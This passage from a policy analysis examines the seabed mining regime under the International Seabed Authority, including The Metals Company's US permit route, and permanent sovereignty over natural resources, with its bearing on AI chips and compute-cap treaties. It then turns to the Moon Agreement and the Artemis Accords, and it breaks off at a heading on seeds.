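The United States therefore attends the Authority as an observer, without a vote or the right to sponsor a miner. American companies can still take part through foreign subsidiaries, as Lockheed Martin did when Britain sponsored its British subsidiary for contracts in 2013 and 2016. In July 2026 the Authority's members elected Italy to a Council seat on the understanding that Italy would give it up if the United States joined, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

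### Contracts without mines

The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 contracts in force at the end of January 2026, 19 of them for nodules. The other 12 cover metal-rich deposits around hot springs and on underwater mountains. Twenty-one contractors hold the contracts, some of them governments and some private companies. They may explore but not mine commercially.

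The Authority adopted exploration rules for nodules in 2000 and for the other two kinds of deposit in 2010 and 2012. It has not yet adopted rules for mining itself. At its session of 13–24 July 2026, the Council worked on the third revision of a complete draft. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported progress on trial mining, regional environmental plans and measures against monopoly. Delegates had not agreed on how to price environmental damage, what rights nearby coastal states should have, or how to share the proceeds. Negotiations will continue into 2027, as the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reported.

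The Council also failed again to agree on how to elect the Economic Planning Commission, and the African Group expressed "profound regret". The Commission is supposed to assess the harm seabed mining might do to producers on land.

The chair of the Legal and Technical Commission told the Council that many contractors had spent significantly less than projected and were slowing their exploration. The contractors blamed the delay in finishing the rules. That explanation suits companies that want the rules finished quickly, and weak investor interest could also have reduced their spending.

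Many members also show little commitment. Only 85 sent representatives to the July 2026 Assembly, 49 were at least two years behind with their contributions, and six had never paid anything.

### The Enterprise and the reserved areas

The Enterprise has an interim director-general, Eden Charles, but no capital, ships or mine. Under the Agreement, the Council should consider making the Enterprise independent when it receives a joint-venture proposal. The Canadian company Nautilus Minerals made one in 2012, and the Council decided the following year that independence was premature. Poland made another approach in 2018. In July 2026, France still thought some steps towards an operating Enterprise were premature. Russia and India pointed out that nobody had defined the "sound commercial principles" that a joint venture must follow.

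While the Enterprise waited, private companies gained access to the reserved areas through small developing states. Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which signed a 15-year exploration contract in July 2011. Tonga sponsored Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), whose contract runs until January 2027. Antsygina explains in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* that The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, now wholly owns both.

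This arrangement follows the letter of the rules. An earlier contractor paid to survey the site and gave it up. A developing state then sponsored a local company to take it, and the company's foreign parent supplied the money. The sponsoring state can earn fees and gains some influence, but most of any profit would go to the parent's shareholders. Nauru and Tonga had neither the technology nor the money to mine, so they needed a partner with both.

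To prevent nominal sponsorship, the Convention requires the sponsor, or its nationals, to have "effective control" of the company, but it does not define the term. Nauru registers and supervises NORI, while The Metals Company owns and directs it, so which of them has control depends on the definition. After several inconclusive sessions, delegates made some progress in July 2026 by asking who actually makes the decisions. They have not agreed on a definition, and a strict one could disqualify many holders of reserved areas.

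Contractors still have to train people from developing countries, and this form of redistribution does happen every year. The African Group wants a study of who benefits from the training and whether it leads to lasting skills in their home countries.

### Royalties and the Common Heritage Fund

The 1994 Agreement left the payment rates to later negotiation. A financial model that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prepared for the Authority used a royalty of 2% of the metal's value for the first five years and 6% after that. Delegates have since discussed other rates, including sliding ones. They have also discussed an "equalization measure", an extra charge meant to stop companies from gaining from a sponsor's low taxes. They have not agreed on final terms.

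The French and Japanese consortium from the earlier example, which sells $500 million of metal a year, shows how the rates compare:

| | Simple charge in the 1982 Convention | Royalty of 2%, then 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Early years | $25 million | $10 million |
| Later years | $60 million | $30 million |

The Authority's own costs come out of this money first. Its Secretary-General proposed a budget of $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028 together, or about $15 million a year. One mine would not cover that at the early rate, but would leave about $15 million at the later rate. That would be about $86,000 for each of the 171 member states if divided equally, or about a fifth of a US cent per person if divided by population. Ten mines paying the later rate would provide about $1.7 million for each state, if their output did not push metal prices down.

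The Finance Committee has studied two ways to use whatever is left. One is direct distribution, in which governments would receive shares under a formula that accounts for population and gives poorer countries more weight. If, for example, the weight were the world's average income per head divided by the country's own, a country at half the average would receive four times as much as an equally populous country at twice the average.

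The alternative is a Common Heritage Fund, which would pool the money and spend it on shared purposes such as ocean research and training. It has little in common with Nepal's proposal of the 1970s except the name. A fund makes sense if direct shares would be too small to matter, but it would take the spending decision away from the governments that are supposed to benefit. In July 2026 Costa Rica, Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and several others asked for a study of all the options and for sharing rules to be set before mining begins.

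Seabed mining may also cause losses that need to be covered. Oceans North, a conservation group that campaigns against the industry, cited an economic study in which producers on land lost $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining, far more than the Authority would earn. That figure leaves out the gains to countries that would buy cheaper metal. The comparison is still a problem for a regime meant to benefit developing states, because those that export the metals could lose more than all developing states together would receive from the Authority.

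### Nauru starts the clock

On 25 June 2021 Nauru told the Authority that NORI intended to apply for a mining contract. This invoked the Agreement's two-year rule, so the Council had until 9 July 2023 to finish the mining regulations or face an application without them.

The Council missed the deadline. Its members disagreed about whether they could turn down an application, the question the drafters had left open in 1994. In 2023 the Council declared that nobody should mine commercially until the rules were in place. It aimed to finish them in 2025 but missed that date too. NORI had planned to apply in June 2025 but did not.

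In practice the rule mostly alarmed governments that did not want to be rushed. A year after Nauru's letter, Palau, Fiji and Samoa launched an alliance for a moratorium.

### The American route

In late March 2025, just before the Council's spring session ended, delegates learned that The Metals Company would take another route and apply to the US government through its American subsidiary, TMC USA, under the 1980 Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act.

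President Trump signed an executive order on 24 April directing federal agencies to speed up licences and permits under the Act for seabed beyond national jurisdiction. TMC USA applied a few days later. According to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026), TMC USA later combined its requests into one application for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published in August 2026. Antsygina notes that the areas TMC USA wants overlap substantially with those NORI and TOML hold under contracts with the Authority. The same parent company could therefore have claims to one site under two legal systems.

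Other companies followed. In June 2026 NOAA found another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., in "substantial compliance" with the application requirements (Schuler 2026, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). Applications under American law cover about 80,000 square kilometres of the areas reserved for the Enterprise. Charles told the Council that if states lost those areas, Pardo and the others who had written common heritage into law would be "turning in their graves".

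American officials told the July session that they had approved nothing so far. NOAA later certified TMC USA's exploration application, a formal step towards a licence. On 30 September two conservation groups sued the agency, accusing it of withholding documents that the Act required it to show the public, including studies of environmental effects (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Their claim concerns procedure under American law, so a victory might delay a licence without settling whether the United States can issue one.

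On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The company's shares rose 13% that morning. NOAA had not announced a decision by 5 December.

News reports often mention these applications alongside a separate American programme. The Northern Miner's *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific* (2026) reported that on 19 November the US government auctioned exploration leases for the seabed off American Samoa, even though a judge had just thrown out the fisheries agency's approval of the sale. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) reported that one company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, about 19 cents an acre. Those waters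 are under American jurisdiction, so the Authority has no say over mining there and common heritage does not apply.

### Can a state outside the treaty mine the Area?

The American case starts from the rule that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Its supporters argue that mining therefore remains a freedom of the high seas for a state outside the Convention, as the 1980 Act assumes.

The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, replied in March 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law. For a country outside the Convention, this can be true only if the ban on mining without the Authority's approval has become customary law. The evidence for that includes the 1970 declaration, which the United States supported, the Convention's near-universal membership, and more than half a century in which nobody has mined the Area commercially. But the lack of mining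 is weak evidence, because mining would have been unprofitable for most of that time.

The United States can also answer that it objected from the beginning. A state that persistently opposes a rule while it is becoming custom is generally not bound by it. American conduct since 1994 complicates this defence, because the United States voted for the Agreement, signed it, and was a provisional member of the Authority until 1998. Signing a treaty also obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratification, unless the state makes clear that it will not join. The United States has never formally withdrawn its signature, though its actions since April 2025 leave little doubt that it does not intend to join.

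No court has ruled on these arguments, and one might never be able to, because the United States has not accepted the Chamber's jurisdiction. In July 2026 Carvalho raised the idea of an advisory opinion in the Assembly. Members could not agree on whether to ask for one or what to ask. Malta, whose ambassador began the seabed debate in 1967, will coordinate the drafting of possible questions for discussion in 2027.

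The law is clearer for states that have joined the regime. Article 137 forbids parties to recognise rights to the Area's minerals acquired outside the regime, and Article 139 requires them to ensure that their nationals comply. Canada, where the parent company is incorporated, is a party, as are all seven countries that made the 1984 licensing agreement with the United States. No member of the Authority could lawfully recognise an American permit as title to the minerals. A miner relying on one would need shipowners, processors, banks and customers willing to accept the legal risk.

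### The Authority's inquiry

Antsygina points out that the Authority can influence American policy only through its own members and contractors, so in July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether any contractors were at risk of breaking their obligations. The following January the Secretary-General wrote to all 21 to ask about possible problems. None reported any, though two called the request unlawful. In March the Legal and Technical Commission singled out two contractors for "specific attention", which Antsygina identifies as NORI and TOML. It asked them whether they had directly or indirectly helped anyone take minerals outside the Convention, or had shared their contract data for that purpose.

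NORI asked for the legal basis of these questions, and the Commission's chair replied that the Commission was not in session. On 5 June NORI and TOML sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, in the first cases between contractors and the Authority. They asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry and to stop the inquiry from affecting NORI's application for a longer contract. The Authority wanted the Chamber to reject every request and make the companies pay its costs.

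In unanimous provisional orders on 18 July, the Chamber let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions well enough for the companies to respond. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) gives the reasoning in NORI's case. Article 189 bars the judges from reviewing the Authority's discretion, but they treated fair procedure as a separate matter they could review. They also found that NORI's right to a fair process was plausible and faced a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm.

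These orders last only until the final decision, and they leave open whether NORI or TOML broke any rule. The Metals Company (2026) welcomed them as a development for the rule of law. Greenpeace's Louisa Casson called the litigation a "distraction tactic" to draw attention away from the American application. Antsygina considers the litigation both a genuine defence of contractors' rights and well-timed leverage. That seems right, since the judges took the procedural complaint seriously and the company gained time.

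Two days after the orders, the Council extended NORI's contract by five years (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Under the Agreement, a contractor can get an extension if it has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but could not finish preparing to mine for reasons beyond its control. France, Germany and others said the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Greenpeace questioned NORI's good faith, arguing that data from the NORI and TOML sites had informed TMC USA's application. The Council gave the Commission until the end of its mid-2027 session to provide the companies with the information they were owed, but Greenpeace International (2026) complained that the Council set no clear deadline for the inquiry itself.

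The remaining issue is whether a contractor is responsible for the actions of another company in its corporate group. NORI, TOML and TMC USA are separate legal persons, so one is not normally liable for what another does. Judge Kittichaisaree wrote in a declaration that the Chamber could consider at the next stage whether the companies were misusing this separation to evade the treaty. If the companies can keep the sites under both systems, other contractors will have good reason to apply in Washington too, as insurance.

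### The campaign for a pause

By the end of July 2026, 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause on seabed mining. They include Mexico, Brazil and Britain. Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of Congo joined most recently. Most do not rule out mining permanently, but argue that scientists know too little about deep-sea life to say what damage mining would do or whether it could be reversed.

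Supporters of faster rulemaking reply that a lack of rules does not stop a country that ignores the Authority. China called agreement on the mining regulations the most effective response to unilateral action. But finished regulations would not bind the United States either. They would mainly make existing contractors less tempted to leave, which is a smaller benefit.

The campaign also shows a conflict within the common heritage principle, under which states are meant both to share the benefits of the seabed and to preserve it. A country can reasonably decide that leaving the nodules in place serves humanity better than a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. Under the Council's voting rules, any member that supports a pause can hold up the regulations, but would find it much harder to defeat an application the Commission had recommended.

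### Did the 1994 concessions fail?

The concessions largely succeeded in getting states to participate. Five of the six states that had passed their own mining laws now belong to the Authority. Every member that spoke in July 2026, including China and Russia, defended the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining in the Area. Some of this support is self-interested, since Chinese organisations hold more exploration contracts than those of any other country, but the compromise was meant to give powerful states an interest in the regime.

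The concessions did not persuade the United States to join the Convention, and better terms probably would not have either. The Agreement ended compulsory technology transfer, yet in 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed technology transfer among American opponents' objections. These opponents also argue that the country already enjoys most of the Convention's benefits without joining. Negotiators can do little about that argument, because every right that other states extend to non-members strengthens it. Senate approval requires a two-thirds vote, so a determined minority was enough to block it.

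For thirty years the American absence did the regime little harm, because nobody was ready to mine. The absence became a serious problem when seabed metals seemed strategically valuable and a company that already held the Authority's contracts could ask a second government for permission. The developing states' losses are also mostly still to come. They have lost little money from their concessions so far, because the 1982 terms would have produced no revenue without a mine. If NOAA grants the permit, the first commercial mine in the Area could owe the Authority nothing. Even the 1980 Act's small levy for the international community expired in 1990.

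## What does permanent sovereignty offer, and does it reach computer chips?

Permanent sovereignty leaves a resource with the state where it lies and gives other states no share of it. Governments relied on it when they took over their oil industries in the 1970s, and it brought them far more money than common heritage has raised from the seabed. But the principle fits chips badly, and a compute treaty built on it would mostly protect the countries that already have chips.

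### The bargain of 1962

In April 1952 Chile proposed at the United Nations that the right of peoples to self-determination should include permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth. According to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*, ten years of drafting followed. The General Assembly adopted resolution 1803 on 14 December 1962 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. France and South Africa voted against it, the Soviet bloc abstained, and the United States and Britain voted in favour.

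Western governments could support the resolution because it protected investors as well as host states. Under the UN General Assembly's *Resolution on the "Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources"* (1962), a state may nationalise foreign companies' property for reasons of public utility, security or national interest, but it must pay the owner "appropriate compensation" under both its own rules and international law. In a dispute, the owner must try the state's courts first, but the two sides can agree to arbitration. States must also observe their investment agreements in good faith.

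The word "appropriate" postponed a dispute over how much compensation companies were owed. The United States held that international law required "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, which in practice meant something close to market value. Many developing countries thought a company that had made high profits for decades deserved much less. The difference could be very large, because an oil company might claim for its pipes and drilling rigs alone or for all the future profit from the field as well.

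### The attempt to change it

A decade later, developing states had the votes to revise the bargain. In December 1973 they passed UN General Assembly resolution 3171, *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources*, under which each state would set the compensation itself. The resolution as a whole passed by 108 votes to 1, with 16 abstentions, but the compensation clause received only 86 votes to 11, with 28 abstentions.

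The Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States followed a year later. It was an initiative of Mexico's president, Luis Echeverría, and became part of the campaign for a New International Economic Order. The UN General Assembly (1974) adopted it by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The six were the United States, Britain, West Germany, Belgium, Denmark and Luxembourg. The main changes appear in Article 2 of the UN General Assembly's *Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States*:

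| | Resolution 1803 (1962) | Charter (1974) |
|---|---|---|
| What the state controls | Its natural wealth and resources | All its wealth, natural resources and economic activities |
| Duty to compensate | The owner "shall be paid" | The state "should" pay |
| How to set the amount | By national rules and international law | By national laws and any circumstances the state considers pertinent |
| Who settles disputes | National courts first, then arbitration if the parties agree | National courts, unless all the states concerned agree otherwise |
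| Contracts with investors | States must observe them in good faith | No specific rule, only a general duty to fulfil international obligations |

Some supporters of the Charter were uneasy about the new terms. In the debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *2315th Plenary Meeting* (1974), Fiji's delegate said his country had stayed out of the committee vote on the compensation clause because the clause left out international law. Paraguay and Bolivia thought the Charter limited sovereignty too much, and objected to Article 3, which requires countries that share a natural resource to inform and consult each other about using it. Paraguay's delegate feared that this might amount to a veto. China's delegate supported the Charter but warned that it would be "only a text on paper" until states fought for it.

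Article 29 of the same Charter declares the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, so developing states used one document to claim sovereignty over resources at home and a share of those at sea. Both claims served their interests. Industrial states argued instead for limits on what a host state could do to investors on land and for free access to minerals at sea.

Developing states argued for sharing technology, a resource they mostly lacked. Under Article 13 of the Charter, every state has a right to benefit from scientific advances, but states only "should" promote transfers, with regard for the rights of technology holders. In talks on a separate code of conduct, which states never adopted, the Group of 77 proposed a preamble calling technology part of the heritage of all humanity.

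### Texaco against Libya

An oil concession gave a company the exclusive right to find, produce and sell the oil in an area, usually for decades, in return for royalties and taxes. Between 1955 and 1968 Texaco and California Asiatic, a subsidiary of Standard Oil of California, acquired interests in 14 Libyan concessions that would last at least 50 years. Clause 16 of the contracts barred Libya from changing the companies' rights without their consent, even by passing a new petroleum law. Lawyers call this a stabilisation clause. Clause 28 sent disputes to arbitration.

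By 1969, the year Muammar Gaddafi took power, oil made up 99.8% of Libya's exports, according to *International Arbitrations between States and Foreign Private Parties* (von Mehren, 1981). On 1 September 1973 Gaddafi's government nationalised 51% of the Libyan interests of nine oil companies. In February 1974 it took the other 49% from three of them, including Texaco and California Asiatic. The decrees promised a committee to set compensation, but the companies' case file contained no evidence that Libya had appointed anyone to it.

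When the companies asked for arbitration, Libya declined to name an arbitrator, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed René-Jean Dupuy, a French law professor, to decide the case alone. Libya took no part, but Dupuy considered a memorandum setting out its objections to arbitration.

In his award, *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), Dupuy called a state's right to nationalise "unquestionable today". But he reasoned that a state also exercises its sovereignty when it signs a contract, so it cannot cite sovereignty to justify breaking one. Libya had promised stable terms for 50 years, so Dupuy ordered it to restore the companies' rights.

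He also had to decide whether the recent UN resolutions had changed the law. He found that resolution 1803 reflected customary law because states from every main group had voted for it, but that the Charter's compensation clause did not because the leading industrial states had opposed it. Developing countries, though a large majority, could not change the rules on foreign investment without the countries that supplied it, just as they could not launch the seabed regime without the countries that had the money and ships.

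Von Mehren, who had been a lawyer for the companies, praised this reasoning as a step towards bridging the gap between rich and poor countries. A. A. Fatouros, another international lawyer, criticised Dupuy for ignoring recent economic trends and confirming the developed countries' traditional position. Both had a point, since Dupuy accepted nationalisation in principle but made it very hard for a state that had signed a stabilisation clause.

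In practice, Libya kept the oil. In September 1977 it settled the case by promising the two companies $152 million worth of crude over 15 months.

The third company, the Libyan American Oil Company (LIAMCO), had a different arbitrator, Sobhi Mahmassani. He thought that ordering Libya to give back the concessions would violate Libya's sovereignty, so he awarded money instead. LIAMCO got about $14 million for its plant and equipment. It also asked for $186 million for the lost concession rights, and Mahmassani awarded $66 million under a formula he called "equitable compensation". Compensation for the equipment alone would have been less than a fifth of the total award.

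### What the oil states still lacked

Ownership changed who received the rent, the profit left after all production costs, including a normal return on capital. Suppose a barrel sells for $10 and costs $1 to produce. Under the equal profit split common in the 1950s, the state would get $4.50. If the state owned the oil and paid a foreign contractor a fee of 50 cents a barrel, it would keep $8.50. Prices also mattered, since crude rose from about $3 a barrel to about $12 in 1973–74, when exporting countries acted together. Article 5 of the Charter affirmed their right to act together.

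Oil states still depended on foreign companies to sell their oil. After Libya took over BP's half of one concession in 1971, it tried to make the other partner, the American firm Bunker Hunt, market BP's share. Bunker Hunt took the issue to arbitration, but Libya nationalised the firm's interest too before the case could proceed.

Middle Eastern oil producers also lacked engineers. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, argue that they remained dependent on foreign expertise after nationalisation because they had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines. Research and engineering stayed abroad, and British companies trained workers to be more productive, not to become experts who could run the industry. Before nationalisation, Iran had also depended on the British company there to refine its oil, some of which the company sold back to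 Iranians at high prices.

This dependence did not always last. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of Aramco by 1980, and the company now refines and sells oil around the world. It also scores its suppliers on how many Saudis they train, how much they pay them and how much research they do in the country. But Saudi Arabia had decades of oil income to build that capacity, and a field that kept producing throughout.

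### Are chips natural wealth?

Resolution 1803 covers "natural wealth and resources", which clearly includes oil, copper and rivers. A chip contains a little silicon and metal, but nearly all its value comes from design and manufacturing. The Charter's broader wording, "all its wealth … and economic activities", could easily include a data centre. But the leading industrial states rejected the Charter, so it would be weak support for a legal claim to chips.

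Suppose an American company builds a data centre in Norway with 100,000 chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. (OpenAI announced a data-centre project in Norway in 2025.) Several parties then control different parts of it:

| Part of the data centre | Who controls it | Does permanent sovereignty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Water power and land | Norway | Yes |
| Building and grid connection | The owner, under Norwegian law | Only to the natural resources they use |
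| Chips | The American company, under Norwegian law while they are there | No, under the 1962 wording |
| Replacement chips | Their makers, and governments that license exports | No |
| Software and cloud services | The supplier, under its contracts and its own country's laws | No |

If Norway nationalised the building and everything in it, it would own a working data centre, but keeping the centre useful would be harder than keeping an oil field productive. The published price of Nvidia's business software starts at $4,500 per chip per year, according to Yew and colleagues. At that price, software for 100,000 chips would cost $450 million a year, if Nvidia were still willing to sell it. Norway would also need new chips from companies and governments it had just antagonised.

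Chips lose value quickly as well. At the 3.3-fold annual growth in world capacity described earlier, a data centre with 1% of the world's compute would have 0.3% after one year and less than 0.1% after two if its owner bought nothing new. By contrast, the oil that Libya took over in 1973 stayed in the ground until Libya wanted to sell it.

A compute cap would reduce this difference, because old chips would keep their share of the total if nobody could add more. But they would still break down, so a state would need permission to replace them and a willing supplier. Owning chips would then matter less than having an allowance and a guaranteed supply.

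### Ordinary jurisdiction over data centres

A state does not need permanent sovereignty to regulate a data centre on its territory. In *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty*, Krishnamurthy describes a broad consensus that ordinary territorial sovereignty applies to the internet because its cables, computers and users are all inside some state. He quotes the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a leading expert guide to the law on cyber operations, on states' authority over "cyber infrastructure, persons, and cyber activities" within their territory. Krishnamurthy would prefer states to have weaker powers, modelled on coastal states' limited rights at sea, but he accepts that the territorial view of current law prevails.

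Norway can therefore tax the data centre, inspect it, restrict its electricity or close it. The United States can give orders to the American company, because international law lets a state regulate its own nationals abroad, but the United States cannot send officials to Norway to switch off the chips without Norwegian consent. A treaty limiting compute could use these existing powers, with each government enforcing the limit on its own territory.

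Permanent sovereignty would add little to this except a political argument that the country's people should benefit. The law on nationalisation could still matter, because data-centre investors may want stabilisation clauses just as oil companies did. If a government promised an investor not to change the rules for 30 years and then joined a compute cap, Dupuy's reasoning would give the investor a strong claim for breach of contract. Governments that expect a cap would do well to exclude it from any such promise.

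### Export controls

States with a strong position in the AI supply chain have used export law, which can affect computing beyond their territory. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover some chips made in other countries with American technology, so the US government can block the sale of a chip that has never been in the United States.

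In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with a rule that would have limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with ways to get more. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. It was still a detailed plan for dividing compute among countries, and the countries facing the quotas had no vote on it.

On 16 October 2026 China published its own draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not using them from abroad through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely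 exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

Both countries are relying on their power over exporters and technology, so neither needs to claim that chips or models are natural resources. A country denied chips could cite Article 32 of the 1974 Charter, which forbids using economic pressure to make another state give up its sovereign rights. But the United States voted against the Charter and could answer that it is protecting its own security.

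### Sovereign AI programmes

Many other countries are trying to reduce their dependence by building "sovereign AI". The term can mean different things. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) separates control over data centres and cloud services, the ability to train leading models at home, and the right to make national rules. Canada has a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, and India and Singapore support models for their own languages. Swiss universities have released Apertus, a model with open weights, data and training method.

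These programmes often seek sovereignty by buying from foreign suppliers. Yew and colleagues report that Nvidia is working with more than ten countries on AI infrastructure, including India, Japan, Denmark and Thailand. Amazon and Microsoft offer "sovereign" cloud services that keep customers' data in Europe, but American law can sometimes require American companies to hand over data stored abroad. A supplier can also withdraw its service, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025.

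Stauffacher considers national control over data centres largely compatible with international cooperation, and sees more danger in countries racing to train their own leading models. His view makes sense for the treaty he proposes, which would apply only to very large training runs. It would hold less well under a cap on total compute, where a hospital data centre in Kenya would count against the same limit as a laboratory in California unless the treaty exempted small users. National programmes that seem harmless today would then become grounds for claiming a larger allowance.

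### How far does the oil comparison go?

Yew and colleagues compare today's sellers of sovereign AI with the American and British companies that ran Middle Eastern oil before nationalisation. Both industries promised economic growth and national strength, and both described their relations with governments as partnerships. Aramco spoke of an "Arabian-American Partnership" while it depended on the Saudi king for access to the oil. The British oil company in Iran used complicated royalty formulas to turn disputes about control into disputes about each side's share.

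Their closest parallel is training. Nvidia has trained over 100,000 AI developers in India, and the researchers ask whether such training teaches general skills or only how to use one company's products. They recommend measuring this directly, as Aramco does with its suppliers, and tracking the data that countries provide. The researchers do not measure dependence themselves. They mainly read company material, including Nvidia blog posts tagged "sovereign" from 2019 to 2025, so their evidence shows more about how companies sell sovereign AI than about what buyers get.

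The researchers also admit that the comparison has a major flaw. Oil companies came to buy something a country already had, while AI companies come to sell it something it lacks. Oil is also found only in certain places, whereas companies present AI as something every country can "grow". The researchers reply that the sale can hide the fact that the host country also supplies the companies with land, electricity, labour and data.

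The comparison with oil is partly right, but countries that host foreign data centres have a much weaker bargaining position than oil states did. Oil states could nationalise because foreign companies could not move the oil fields. A country hosting a foreign data centre has much less to seize, and the company can find electricity and land elsewhere. The states most like the oil producers are those that control the supply of chips, above all the United States and Taiwan.

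### Who gains if each state keeps its compute?

The United States would gain most, since it has about three-quarters of the world's compute by the Oxford Martin estimate. China would keep its much smaller share and stay well ahead of everyone else, but it would give up the chance to match the United States. It might still accept, because the freeze would also stop the American lead from growing.

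For host countries such as Norway, the result would depend on whether the treaty counted compute by location or by ownership. If Norway held the allowance for every chip on its territory, it could charge the American company to use that allowance or reserve some of the capacity for Norwegians. If the United States held the allowance because the owner was American, Norway would get little beyond taxes and electricity sales, and the company could move the chips to a country with cheaper power.

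Countries with almost no compute would be worse off than they are now. Many can still buy chips, and those with plenty of power or minerals can bargain with companies looking for new sites. A freeze would end most of these purchases and much of the demand for sites. Stauffacher expects most nations to reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them", and a treaty that let each state keep what it has would invite that complaint.

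## Have other common-heritage claims gone the same way?

Most have gone the same way, but some redistribution has survived. Few states accepted a 1979 treaty that made the Moon common heritage. Developing countries supported treating crop seeds as common heritage, then abandoned the idea, and later pooled some of their seeds again under a treaty that still operates. Equatorial countries failed to win sovereignty over satellite positions, but every country later got a satellite position reserved for it in part of the radio spectrum. A 2023 agreement revived common heritage for genetic material from the high seas, though companies do not yet owe anything under it.

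### The Moon

By 1979, only the United States and the Soviet Union had brought anything back from the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had already banned national claims in space and made its exploration and use the "province of all mankind". Bird (2025), in *Can Space Resources and Common Heritage Be Successful Intertwined*, concludes from the negotiating record that states understood this phrase as a duty to share findings, not income.

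The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), or Moon Agreement, went further. Article 11 makes the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind and bars anyone from owning the resources "in place". The parties must set up an international regime when mining "is about to become feasible". The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon.

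These terms were much softer than the 1982 seabed rules. They included no international mining company, no production ceiling and no duty to sell technology. Bird suggests that the drafters may have learned from the law of the sea. In 1979 that could only have meant the negotiations, since the Convention was not adopted until 1982.

The softer terms did not persuade the major spacefaring states to ratify. The UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 11 signatories and 17 parties, and Fukushima (2026) still counted 17 parties in August 2026. France and India signed but never ratified. LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists no ratification by Russia or by the United States, where Leigh Ratiner had lobbied against the Agreement. In 1994 the General Assembly considered revising the Agreement but left it unchanged.

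Governments that wanted mining then wrote their own rules. A 2015 American law, published by govinfo, lets a citizen who recovers a space resource "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws over the next six years. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, in one case for $1, mainly to establish that such sales are lawful.

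These laws extend the high-seas rule of free taking to the Moon. Bird finds some support for this in a 1969 report of the UN seabed committee. Delegates there noted that existing bans on claiming territory in space and Antarctica did not by themselves prevent anyone from exploiting resources. Russia disagrees, and told a UN working group that material from space cannot become private property even after someone extracts it.

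The United States also gathered allies through the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for exploring the Moon and other celestial bodies that it launched with seven other countries in 2020. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently a national claim to territory, and the only benefits they agree to share are scientific data. Djibouti became the 72nd signatory, and the eighth from Africa, on 14 September 2026 (NASA, 2026). Vietnam became the 78th six weeks later (Shaw, 2026).

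At least nine of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties have also signed the Artemis Accords. Australia, one of the nine, sees no conflict between the two. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in July 2022 and gave notice less than six months later that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. This was the first withdrawal from any of the five UN space treaties, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. Listner's *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement* describes the decision as unsurprising, given the country's plans for its space industry.

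Bird's view that the Accords' members appear to be rejecting common heritage for space is probably too strong for many of them. A small country that signs gets closer contact with NASA, takes on no legal obligation and gives up no income it could otherwise expect soon.

States are still arguing at the United Nations about how to share the benefits from space resources. Freeland and Ahmed's July 2025 *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* separates points that have a general common understanding from points that don't. The second group includes possible rules on benefit-sharing and technology transfer, but also the American view that extraction is not a territorial claim. In *Outer Space*, the United Nations' transcript of an April 2026 session, the working group's chair aims for consensus by 2027. The principles would only be recommendations.

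China has supported common heritage for the ocean alongside the Group of 77, but in the submission that Bird reviewed, it limited the shareable benefits of space to data and research. China has brought back lunar samples itself, so it has less to gain from a rule that shares the proceeds.

### Why developing countries changed sides on seeds

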